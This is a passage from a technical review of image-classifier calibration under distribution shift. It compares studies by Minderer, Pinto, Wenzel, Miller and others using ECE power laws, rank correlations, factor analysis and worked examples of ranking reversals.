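Scaling first makes sense for comparing architectures. It is less useful for predicting how a model will behave as released, because many people use models without scaling them. Underconfidence has also become more common since 2021, and *Beyond Overconfidence* reports the same falling ECE for the newer families ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT.

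### A power law linking calibration to accuracy

Under shift, models that made more mistakes also had a higher ECE. Within each family, Minderer and colleagues found that a simple curve described this relationship:

$$y = a x^k$$

Here $x$ is the classification error on a dataset, $y$ is the ECE on that dataset after temperature scaling, and $a$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the family. The exponent $k$ sets how fast calibration gets worse as accuracy falls. Doubling the error doubles the ECE when $k$ is 1 and multiplies it by about 2.5 when $k$ is 1.31, as for BiT on corrupted images. The constant $a$ is the ECE the curve would reach if every answer were wrong.

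They fitted one curve to the corrupted images and another to all the other datasets. The table gives the fitted constants and the ECE that each curve implies when half the answers are wrong.

| Family | *a*, corrupted | *k*, corrupted | ECE at error 0.5 | *a*, other | *k*, other | ECE at error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| ViT | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
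| BiT | 0.23 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.13 |
| SimCLR | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| CLIP | 0.07 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 3.45 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet | 0.13 | 3.24 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.03 |

A curve like this would let someone forecast a model's ECE under shift from its error rate under shift. They would still need some labelled images from the new setting, but fewer than they would need to estimate ECE directly, because that requires dividing the images among many bins. If a ViT model gets 40% of a set of corrupted images wrong, its curve gives an ECE of 0.037. Based on BiT's curve, a BiT model would need an error rate below 25% on the same images to match that, so ViT will be better calibrated unless BiT is much more accurate.

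Differences in the models' error rates on the same images matter when comparing their ECE. AlexNet has the lowest ECE in the table at an error of 0.5, but its error is already close to 0.5 on clean ImageNet, while a ViT model reaches that error only under heavy corruption.

The fitted curves also suggest that corruption changes the ranking of model families below the top. At a given accuracy on clean ImageNet, SimCLR is worse calibrated than BiT. On corrupted images, BiT's fitted calibration error reaches 0.093 when half its answers are wrong, while SimCLR's stays below that even if all its answers are wrong. Taken at face value, the curves imply that SimCLR would be better calibrated than BiT on any corruption that severe.

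Forecasts for natural shifts would be less useful. At an error of 0.5, ViT's curve for the other datasets gives about twice the ECE of its curve for corrupted images, so a forecast based on corruptions would be far too optimistic. At the same error, the curves for five of the families on the other datasets are also nearly equal, with values between 0.10 and 0.13. Each curve is based on only a few datasets and the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for ViT's $a$ from 0.09 to 0.38. But the curves give little evidence that ViT is better calibrated than BiT on natural shifts at equal accuracy. ViT's lead on those datasets may come largely from making fewer mistakes.

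The curves also cannot rank models within a family by calibration on clean data. They all rise with classification error, which implies that the more accurate of two models in a family is better calibrated. This holds under severe corruption, but on clean ImageNet the larger, more accurate models had higher ECE.

### Pareto sets in place of rank correlations

Minderer and colleagues did not calculate a rank correlation between ECE on ImageNet and ECE on shifted data in the main text or appendix. Their evidence is a set of scatter plots of ECE against classification error, and the observation that models that are Pareto-optimal on ImageNet remain so on the natural shifts. One advantage of this approach is that its results depend little on how ECE is calculated. When they repeated the plots with eight variants of the measure, the same families tended to be Pareto-optimal, although the order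 of the BiT models on ImageNetV2 changed slightly.

But staying Pareto-optimal is a weaker property than keeping the same calibration rank. The most accurate model in a pool is always Pareto-optimal, however badly calibrated it is. If the accuracy ranking holds under shift, that model stays in the Pareto set even if its calibration rank changes.

The Pareto claim is also hard to reconcile with the reversal by size. On clean images, a small ViT can be Pareto-optimal because the larger ones are more accurate but have a higher ECE. When the ECE order reverses under distribution shift, the larger ones have both lower error and lower ECE, so the small one is no longer Pareto-optimal. The two findings are compatible only if the Pareto claim is more about families than individual models, or if the natural shifts did not reverse the order by size in the relevant families.

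### A second test with newer architectures

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) ran a similar comparison in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They doubted the growing view that transformers are better calibrated than convolutional networks, because earlier studies had left out the best recent convolutional designs. They tested 13 models from four families, without temperature scaling: BiT and ViT again, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional family) and Swin (a newer kind of transformer). The shifted data were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. They found no clear winner across the datasets.

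Both ViT models had a lower ECE than all six BiT models on ImageNet and on all four shifted sets, but the ranking of all 13 models was less consistent across the datasets. Pinto and colleagues list every model's ECE on every dataset, which is enough to calculate the correlations missing from the 2021 study.

| Rank correlation with ECE on ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
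|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Without the two Swin models | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| The six BiT models only | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.09 | −0.83 |
| All 13, with image settings chosen for each model | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so in the first row only the correlation for ImageNetV2, the mildest shift, is significant. Much of the change in ranking comes from Swin. Swin-B ranked twelfth on ImageNet, with an ECE of 0.084, and second on ImageNet-R, with 0.022. An ECE that falls so far under shift almost certainly means that the model was underconfident to begin with. Minderer and colleagues would have removed that underconfidence by scaling first. Pinto and colleagues give no figures for scaled models, so it's unclear how much of the ranking would have held after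 scaling.

The BiT models kept the same calibration order on ImageNetV2, but the order nearly reversed on ImageNet-A, where the largest model moved from last place to first. This resembles the reversal by size that Minderer and colleagues saw under severe corruption. ImageNet-A may exaggerate the reversal, because its makers selected images that fool a 50-layer ResNet, which is the architecture of the smallest BiT model. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the changes in order, since BiT models got only about a third of the sketches right and their order there barely changed.

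The last row of the table gives the most reason to worry about relying on ImageNet rankings. Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped images the same way for every model in their main results, but in an appendix they used the settings that a popular software library recommends for each model. This made the BiT models much more accurate and roughly halved most of their ECEs on ImageNet. One of them, BiT-R101x1, rose from seventh place to first on ImageNet, but was only eighth on ImageNet-R and on the sketches, and eleventh on ImageNet-A. This change in image processing was enough to eliminate the weak positive relationship, as the correlations fell on all four datasets and three became negative.

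In the main results, four models are Pareto-optimal on ImageNet: ConvNeXt-XL, ConvNeXt-L and the two ViT models. Only ConvNeXt-XL stays Pareto-optimal on all four shifted sets, and it would have done so whatever its ECE, because it is also the most accurate model on each of them. Neither ViT model is Pareto-optimal on any shifted set.

These results show that adding two newer model families was enough to change which models were best calibrated. They do not overturn the 2021 finding for the models it covered, because the set of models is different and the models are unscaled.

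### Whether the ranking matters for decisions

Within a family, a buyer often has to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues tested which choice costs less when the user can decline to use some of the model's answers, as when a clinic passes the least confident cases to a doctor. Each referral has a fixed cost and each mistake among the remaining cases has a higher one. If a referral costs 1, a mistake costs $c$, the clinic refers a share $r$ of cases, and the model is wrong on a share $e$ of the others, the average cost per case is

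$$r + c(1-r)e.$$

On ImageNet, they compared the BiT models R152x4 (152 layers, four times the standard width) and R50x1 (50 layers, standard width). The larger model's classification error was 0.08 lower, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. At referral rates up to 70%, the larger model had a lower total penalty for every mistake penalty they tried, up to about 100 times the penalty for a referral. The smaller model did better only at higher referral rates, where the classifier would be of little use.

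Other pairs gave similar results on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The most evenly matched pair was ViT-B/32 and a ResNeXt-WSL model, with one having a 0.03 lower ECE and the other a 0.03 lower classification error. The more accurate model still incurred a smaller penalty in most settings. Minderer and colleagues therefore advise choosing the most accurate model available in a family, regardless of its ECE. If that advice is right, the reversal by size hardly matters in practice, since the larger model is the better choice on clean data too.

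However, this test is not a good measure of the value of calibration. Both models refer the same share of cases, so their costs differ only through $e$, which depends on how a model ranks its answers by confidence and not on the confidence values themselves. If a model doubled its stated chance of error on every case, it would refer the same cases at the same cost, although its ECE could be far worse.

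Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove that recalibration that keeps the order of the confidences doesn't change which answers are accepted at any given referral rate, or how accurate they are. Temperature scaling can reorder a few answers when there are more than two classes, because confidence then depends on all the logits, but the effect is small. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of network, temperature scaling lowered ECE every time but hardly improved the choice of which answers to accept. Ensembles, which reorder the answers, improved that choice the most.

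Calibration matters more if the clinic fixes a confidence threshold in advance, for example by accepting every diagnosis with confidence above 0.95. With an overconfident model, the clinic then accepts too many diagnoses, and the share it accepts can change when the scanner does. A model with a slightly higher error rate but a much lower ECE under shift could easily be the better choice then, and the comparison of the two BiT models doesn't rule this out.

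## 2022: An assay of 172 dataset pairs finds that calibration transfers worst of all metrics

Another large study raised hopes that ordinary test results could predict results under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ID data against its accuracy on shifted data. The models lost accuracy under shift, but for many kinds of shift the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

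The line appears after a change of scale. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out accuracies near 0 and 1, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + b,$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for every model. As long as $a$ is positive, the more accurate of two models on ID data is also the more accurate under shift. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of the dataset, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2 it accounted for 99.6%, and for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, 98.4%. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. Training a model for longer, or on more of the same data, moved it along the line rather than off it.

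Where such a line exists, choosing the best model under shift only requires choosing the best model on ID data. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes the finding as a useful tool for model selection. But Miller and colleagues found exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

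These results are about accuracy, and ECE under shift also depends on how far confidence falls. Ranking models by calibration also takes more precision than ranking them by accuracy. For their most regular shifts, Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line predicts accuracy to within one percentage point (0.01). An error that size hardly matters when accuracies differ by tens of points, but it can easily reorder models whose ECEs differ by a few hundredths.

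### Nine architectures on ten tasks

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, compared accuracy, calibration and several other metrics under the same conditions. They used nine networks pretrained on ImageNet: three convolutional networks, three transformers and three built mainly from fully connected layers. They fine-tuned each network by training it further on labelled images from a new dataset, then tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on other datasets with the same classes.

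The study used 36 datasets, grouped into ten tasks. In six of the tasks, each dataset served in turn as the in-distribution data and each of the others as shifted data, so a task with four datasets gives 12 pairs. The other four tasks come from the WILDS benchmark and have one fixed pair each. The last two columns of the table give the average classification error of DeiT, a transformer and the most accurate of the nine architectures overall.

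| Task | Images | Pairs | ID error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVIRO | Simulated back seats of ten car models | 90 | 0.014 | 0.219 |
| DomainNet | Objects in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 30 | 0.316 | 0.703 |
| PACS | Objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 12 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| VLCS | Objects in four collections of photographs | 12 | 0.118 | 0.328 |
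| Office-Home | Objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | 12 | 0.131 | 0.341 |
| Terra Incognita | Animals photographed by automatic cameras in four places | 12 | 0.127 | 0.661 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from different hospitals | 1 | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from different years | 1 | 0.468 | 0.543 |
| iWildCam | Animals photographed by cameras in new places | 1 | 0.275 | 0.289 |
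| RXRX1 | Cells under a microscope | 1 | 0.925 | 0.939 |

For each dataset, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned every architecture in 24 ways, combining three ways of altering the training images, two learning rates, two lengths of training, and a choice between updating the whole network and updating only its last layer. This gives 216 networks per dataset. They also fine-tuned on subsets with 100 or 10 images per class. In total, the study covers more than 31,000 networks.

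Each network has six scores. The first three are classification error, ECE (calculated with ten bins) and negative log-likelihood, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Two more measure the error on images altered to make the network misclassify them, one with small alterations and the other with larger ones. The last, demographic disparity, measures how differently the network treats two groups of images. An algorithm forms the groups to bring out such differences, so they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

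The researchers also made corrupted copies of the ID test images, using 17 types of corruption at five severities. They calculated every score on these copies except the two adversarial ones.

### One correlation per pair, then an average

To see how well ID calibration predicts calibration under shift, Wenzel and colleagues calculated, for each of the 172 dataset pairs, Spearman's correlation between the networks' ECEs on the ID dataset and on the shifted one. They did the same for every other combination of metrics.

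They then averaged the correlations so that each task counts equally. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation for pair $i$ and $T_t$ is the set of pairs in task $t$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i \in T_t}\rho_i.$$

Pooling the networks from all the pairs into a single correlation would be misleading, as an invented example shows. On an easy pair of datasets, three networks have ID ECEs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and shifted ECEs of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. On a hard pair, the ID ECEs are 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and the shifted ECEs are 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25. The order reverses on both pairs, so the rank correlation within each is −1. Pooling all six results gives +0.54, because both ECEs are higher on the hard pair. That positive correlation wouldn't help someone choose between networks for one dataset.

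The equal weights also matter because SVIRO supplies 90 of the 172 pairs. A plain average would mostly reflect results on simulated car seats, whereas with equal weights SVIRO makes up a tenth of the score. However, the four WILDS tasks make up 40% of the score with only one pair each. The single Camelyon17 pair counts as much as all 90 SVIRO pairs, even though Miller and colleagues found erratic accuracy on that dataset.

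### What predicts calibration on shifted data

According to Wenzel and colleagues, all the metrics transferred from ID to shifted data moderately well on average, with adversarial error transferring best and ECE worst. A network that was well calibrated on ID data was not necessarily well calibrated on shifted data. They call this an important problem because many systems in use are calibrated only on ID data.

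The paper gives the score for ECE only in a bar chart and a correlation matrix. The text implies a score of 0.49 for classification error, so ECE, which transfers worst, must score lower. If ID and shifted scores are jointly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.49 means that whichever of two random networks does better on ID data also does better under shift about two times in three. For calibration the odds would be worse, though still better than even if the link is moderate. Elsewhere, the researchers make the stronger claim that ID calibration does not predict calibration under shift without other shifted data to test on. That is hard to reconcile with a moderate link, and the safer reading is that ECE was the weakest of the metrics they compared.

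ECE on the corrupted copies was a much better guide to ECE on the shifted datasets than ECE on the clean images was. ECE was the only metric for which corruption helped. For classification error, the corrupted copies were a slightly worse guide than the clean images, with a score of 0.44. They also added almost no information, since the correlation between corrupted error and the part of the shifted error that ID error did not explain was only 0.01.

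This difference probably arises because testing on corrupted images, unlike testing on clean ones, partly reveals how much the gap between a network's confidence and accuracy widens under shift. Such a test is less necessary for accuracy, because networks that make fewer mistakes on clean images also tend to make fewer on corrupted ones (average correlation 0.68).

Measurement noise could also explain some of the poor transfer of ID calibration. ECE is much harder to estimate than classification error, which is a simple count of mistakes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) starts from the known result that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without assumptions about the data. It also finds that the usual estimates based on bins are a poorer approximation than its own measure, which compares predictions with neighbouring probabilities.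 If two networks have nearly the same ECE on clean images, estimation errors can put them in the wrong order, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The networks' ECEs are probably further apart on corrupted images, so the same errors would change their order less.

The best predictor for every metric, including ECE, was the same metric on other shifted datasets. For a network fine-tuned on photographs, its average ECE on paintings and cartoons would predict its ECE on sketches. A developer can only use this predictor if such datasets exist and have labels. The comparison with other predictors is not entirely fair, because the four WILDS tasks have only one shifted dataset each, so this predictor can only be scored on the remaining six tasks. If the WILDS pairs were unusually hard to predict, leaving them out would make this predictor look better than it is.

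Unexpectedly, demographic disparity seemed to be a good proxy for calibration under shift, although it did not predict accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps a network that treats two groups of familiar images very differently relies on features that are reliable for only one group, and stays confident when those features become unreliable.

### Calibration as a separate factor

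The same data can show whether calibration is mostly a by-product of accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many measured ones. They built a table with one row for each network fine-tuned on a full dataset, up to 7,776 in all, and 16 columns. The columns held the six scores on ID data, the four available ones on corrupted data, and the six scores averaged over the shifted datasets. Factor analysis approximates each column as a weighted sum of a few factors,

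$$c_j \approx \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k,$$

where the weight $\lambda_{jk}$, called a loading, lies between −1 and 1 and gives the strength of the link between column $j$ and factor $k$.

They kept four factors, each of which accounted for at least as much variation as a single column of scores. One covered classification error, adversarial error and log-likelihood. Another appeared in almost all the scores on shifted data and in no others. The remaining two each mostly reflected a single metric, ECE in one case and demographic disparity in the other. They concluded that a network's calibration is largely independent of its classification error.

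This seems to conflict with the power laws of Minderer and colleagues, in which ECE rises with classification error. They expected some such link, since random noise in a network's scores would make both worse. But their curves follow the same models from clean images to badly shifted ones, and error and ECE both rise as the shift gets worse. The factor analysis puts the clean, corrupted and shifted results in separate columns and puts every column on the same scale. This removes the common rise and leaves only the differences between the rows.

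How closely calibration follows accuracy also depends on which networks are in the pool. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) examined thousands of networks from a benchmark for automated architecture design. ECE was strongly correlated with accuracy among the 1,000 most accurate networks, but the correlation disappeared among the top 4,000. The 2022 study's pool also contains weak networks, including some that had not finished learning because their learning rate and training time did not suit the dataset. Its result might have been different for well-trained networks alone.

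Another weakness is that the table pools networks from all 36 datasets, which the researchers avoided doing in their correlations. If every network were badly calibrated on one dataset and well calibrated on another, ID and shifted ECE would be correlated in the table even if the shift changed the order of the networks within each dataset. The shared factor for ECE therefore isn't evidence that calibration rankings carry over.

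### Tasks that point in opposite directions

Some correlations between metrics changed sign from one task to another. On Terra Incognita, better ID calibration correlated strongly with higher accuracy on photographs from other places, but on FMoW it correlated strongly with lower accuracy on later satellite images.

Wenzel and colleagues do not suggest a cause. For FMoW, longer training may have made the networks both more accurate and more overconfident, an effect Guo and colleagues described in 2017. The FMoW result comes from a single dataset pair, so it may not hold for satellite images in general.

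Results were also mixed for calibration measured on several datasets. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* recommends setting a minimum ID accuracy and then choosing the model with the lowest average ECE over several training environments. The idea is that a model that is well calibrated in all of them probably doesn't depend on features peculiar to one. In the 2022 study, networks with a low ECE on other shifted datasets were more accurate under shift on Office-Home but less accurate on DomainNet.

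Accuracy also often failed to follow the line that Miller and colleagues had found. The relationship was clear for almost all pairs in DomainNet and Office-Home. On SVIRO and Camelyon17, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different accuracies under shift. On Terra Incognita, either ID accuracy was unrelated to accuracy in a new place, or every network did badly there whatever its ID accuracy. But Wenzel and colleagues never found that accuracy under shift tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, so they still advise choosing the network with the highest ID accuracy.

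Later work suggests that these patterns depend on the choice of models and test images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 3,000 models on photographs from three of the Terra Incognita sites and tested them on the fourth. ID and shifted accuracy had a linear correlation of 0.89, whereas the 2022 study had found almost no relationship between them on this task. The earlier study trained each network on only one site, and its architectures and training were less varied.

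Salaudeen and colleagues then searched for test images on which the trend reversed. They found 1,000, about 16% of those from the fourth site, for which the correlation was −0.77. Many showed animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The search was designed to find a negative correlation, but the researchers checked the result on models not used in the search, and randomly selected images still showed the positive trend. They studied accuracy, not calibration. But if models can rank in opposite orders for accuracy on different parts of one dataset, the same could be true for calibration, and a single ECE for a whole shifted dataset would not reveal it.

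### What the average can hide

An average correlation of, say, 0.2 could mean that every pair has a correlation of about 0.2, or that half the pairs have a correlation of 0.8 and the other half −0.4. In the second case, ID calibration would be a good guide for some shifts and a misleading one for others. Wenzel and colleagues published a correlation matrix for each task, but their text does not discuss how the correlation between ID and shifted ECE varies between tasks.

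A network's mean confidence can't exceed 1, so its signed gap can't exceed its error rate. On SVIRO, the best-tuned versions of the nine architectures had average ID errors between 0.014 and 0.047. If they were overconfident, their gaps on ID data differed by less than 0.05. Their errors under shift were between 0.22 and 0.27, so their gaps could differ much more there. Any lead in ID calibration on SVIRO is therefore small and could easily disappear under shift.

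On iWildCam and RXRX1, by contrast, the average error of every architecture changed by less than 0.06 between ID and shifted data. With so little loss of accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy is less likely to widen, so calibration rankings might hold quite well. RXRX1 is also unusual because even the best architecture got 87% of the ID images wrong.

Differences between architectures may also be more stable than differences between individual networks. Wenzel and colleagues list the average errors of nine architectures, using the best image alterations for each dataset. In that list, the rank correlation between ID and shifted error is 0.99, compared with an average of 0.49 across individual dataset pairs. Even on Terra Incognita, the correlation between the architectures' average errors is 0.75. Averaging removes much of the variation between datasets and fine-tuning methods,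 leaving mostly differences in the quality of the architectures. There is no such list for ECE, so it's unclear whether calibration would show the same pattern. If it did, that would partly reconcile the study with the stable order of families that Minderer and colleagues found.

Wenzel and colleagues trained each configuration only once, because the experiments already took the equivalent of 17 years on a single graphics processor. Two runs of the same configuration can differ by chance, and among 216 similar networks these differences change many of the rankings. But repeating the runs would not necessarily have made the rankings on ID and shifted data agree. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, and accuracy at the new hospital still varied widely among models with similar ID accuracy.

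All nine networks also started from ImageNet pretraining, so the results may not apply to networks trained from scratch or pretrained on much larger collections. Each architecture's original developers had pretrained it with their own settings, and sometimes on different data. Only the vision transformer ViT-B was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A difference between two architectures could therefore come from their pretraining rather than their design.

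## Why the large studies disagree: the pool of models, the spread of scores and the metric

The 2019, 2021 and 2022 studies used different models and datasets and calculated calibration error in different ways, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree. A direct test would rank uncertainty methods, architectures and fine-tuning runs on the same images with the same measure. None of the three studies did this, so the evidence comes from parts of their results and from other work. That evidence clearly shows that the choice of models can change the correlation between in-distribution calibration and calibration under shift, but how much of the disagreement this explains is still conjecture.

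### Which models are in the pool

Minderer and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2019 study to the pool of models, and two other comparisons show that the choice of models can affect the result this much. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tian and colleagues, leaving out the methods that only adjust a trained network's outputs nearly doubles the correlation between clean and corrupted ECE. In the results of Pinto and colleagues, leaving out the two Swin models more than doubles the correlation between calibration on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R. The images, the metric and the remaining models are the same in each case.

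The pattern that architectures keep their order and methods don't does not always hold. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders and found that those rankings were unstable too. The medical results of Sharifdeen and colleagues fit the pattern, but only for calibration methods, because they did not rank architectures on the same data. For their rankings of methods, the median Kendall correlation was −0.05, almost the same as the average, so a few extreme cases did not drag the average down. They also warn that their outside datasets differed in several ways at once, including how the images were taken, who the patients were and how common each class was.

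A better guess is that the reason for a model's low ECE matters. If a developer lowered it by adjusting the model's confidence on ID data, the improvement is a poor guide to how far confidence will fall when the data change. This would explain why temperature scaling loses its advantage under heavy corruption. Nobody has tested this by grouping a large pool of models by the source of their calibration and comparing the correlations.

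One method's advantage over another can also depend on the underlying network. In the 2019 study, the ensemble's advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. Lehmann and colleagues tested ensembles on satellite images with simulated cloud. With the Prithvi-v2-300 encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at severity 1 and by 0.026 at severity 3, but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

Temperature scaling also changes how models rank on ID calibration. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* measured the ECE of thousands of networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images before and after scaling, and found a Kendall correlation close to zero between the two sets of scores. The 2021 study's clearest results come from scaled models, while Wenzel and colleagues describe no scaling step, so the two studies could have started from very different ID rankings even with identical networks.

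### Whether calibration belongs to an architecture

The 2021 result suggests that some architectures are inherently better calibrated than others. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* tests this idea on a much larger scale. It uses 39,234 small convolutional architectures from a public collection, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet with 120 classes, for a total of 117,702 networks.

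The architectures come in two groups. In the first, all networks share the same skeleton and differ only in a small repeated block, where each of six connections can be one of five operations. This gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. In the second, the block is fixed and the widths of five layers vary. The researchers calculated 102 measures for each network. Ninety of these came from five kinds of binned calibration error, each calculated with nine different bin counts, before and after temperature scaling.

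They then ranked the 6,466 architectures in the first group by ECE on each dataset and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. The ranking on CIFAR-10 barely correlated with the one on CIFAR-100 and did not correlate with the one on the small ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the small ImageNet agreed more closely. Eleven vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on each dataset, gave similar results to the convolutional networks. The researchers advise against choosing an architecture for its calibration on a different dataset.

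The second group suggests that the order changes partly because width affects calibration differently on different datasets. On the small ImageNet, widening the network raised ECE from about 0.03 to 0.08. On CIFAR-10, width had only a modest effect, and calibration got worse over the first few sizes and then improved.

These results do not show what happens under distribution shift. Each network had its own weights and set of classes, and the researchers tested it on images from the dataset they had trained it on. A shift changes the images but not the network. A trained network could keep its place in a ranking when the images get blurry, even if the same architecture would rank differently after training on another task.

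The results are evidence against treating good calibration as a fixed property of an architecture. But the pool is narrow. Its thousands of networks share one skeleton, so they are more like members of a single family than like the seven families of 2021. Larger architectural differences, such as that between a vision transformer and a ResNet, might carry over better.

### Small leads and unequal decay

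The signed gap between confidence and accuracy explains why close scores are a problem. A model's gap under shift is its ID gap plus the widening, $g' = g + w$. Suppose the gap of an overconfident model grows steadily with severity $s$, at a decay slope $b$, so that $w = bs$. If model 1 starts with the smaller gap but has the steeper slope, the two models change places at severity

$$s^* = \frac{g_2 - g_1}{b_1 - b_2}.$$

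Minderer and colleagues trained one large BiT model for two different lengths of time. On ImageNet, the version with less training had an ECE of 0.019, against 0.028 for the other. If its ECE rose by 0.003 more per severity grade than the other's, its lead of 0.009 would be gone at severity 3. The clean ECEs of the 16 satellite encoders span 0.044, and the same difference in slope would take almost 15 grades to erase a lead that large, on a scale that has only five.

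The same reasoning gives the correlation for a whole pool. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of the widenings divided by the standard deviation of the ID gaps, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two. The correlation between ID gaps and shifted gaps is then

$$\text{corr}(g, g') = \frac{1 + rk}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 + 2rk}}.$$

The table shows what this implies for different values of $k$ and $r$. The formula gives the ordinary linear correlation, which is usually close to Spearman's when the values follow bell curves.

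| Correlation between ID gap and widening (*r*) | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.87 | 0.45 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

When the ID scores are far apart compared with the widenings ($k$ = 0.5), the ranking holds whatever the value of $r$. When the scores are close together, the ranking depends almost entirely on $r$, that is, on whether the gaps that start smallest also widen least. Because the widenings grow with severity, $k$ does too, so a ranking that holds under mild shift can fail under severe shift.

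The 2021 families separated more clearly under shift after temperature scaling, even though scaling pushes the ID scores together. This is probably because $r$ was positive across families, since ViT and MLP-Mixer had both the lowest ECE and the slowest decay. Within most families $r$ was negative, which is why the order by size reversed.

The arithmetic is certain, but we can't tell whether it explains the disagreement among the three studies, because none of them reports $k$ and $r$ for its pool. One result also gives little support to the idea that harder shifts weaken every ranking. Wenzel and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the share of accuracy that networks lost under shift, and found no clear relation between difficulty and how well ID scores predicted shifted accuracy. They tested predictions of accuracy, though, and calibration may behave differently.

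### Families that hold while their members reverse

A single correlation can also hide two opposite patterns. In an example with invented figures, model families X and Y each have a small and a large model.

| Model | ID ECE | Shifted ECE | Increase | ID rank | Shifted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-small | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 1 | 2 |
| X-large | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 2 | 1 |
| Y-small | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 3 | 4 |
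| Y-large | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.066 | 4 | 3 |

Every model moves by one place, so the sum of the squared rank differences is 4 and Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6.$$

Within each family, however, the order reverses completely, so the correlation is −1. Someone could rely on the ID ranking to choose between X and Y, but would pick the wrong size of X if they relied on it for that too.

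This is because a higher ID error goes with a larger increase across all four models (a correlation of 0.86) but with a smaller increase within a family.

With more families, the reversals nearly vanish from the overall figure. If $f$ families of $m$ models keep their order and every family reverses internally, the correlation over all the models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2(m^2 - 1)}{f^2m^2 - 1}.$$

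For seven families of four models, roughly the size of the 2021 study, this comes to 0.96. A researcher could report that figure as strong evidence that calibration rankings hold under shift, even though the ID ranking would be wrong for every pair of models from the same family.

Minderer and colleagues' 2021 results show both parts of this pattern, as do Pinto and colleagues' ImageNet-A results for BiT and ViT.

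It is less clear whether grouping also explains the weak 2022 result. Wenzel and colleagues avoided grouping by dataset, but each of their correlations still mixes architectures and fine-tuning settings. The architectures might keep their calibration ranking under shift while the fine-tuning settings change theirs, which would produce a weak correlation overall. Computing the correlation separately across the architectures' average ECEs and across runs of a single architecture would answer the question.

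### Accuracy as a common cause

Calibration rankings might also hold under shift because accuracy rankings do. If inaccurate models tend to be badly calibrated, and the same models are inaccurate before and after a shift, then the same models will tend to be badly calibrated both times, even if calibration doesn't carry over independently of accuracy.

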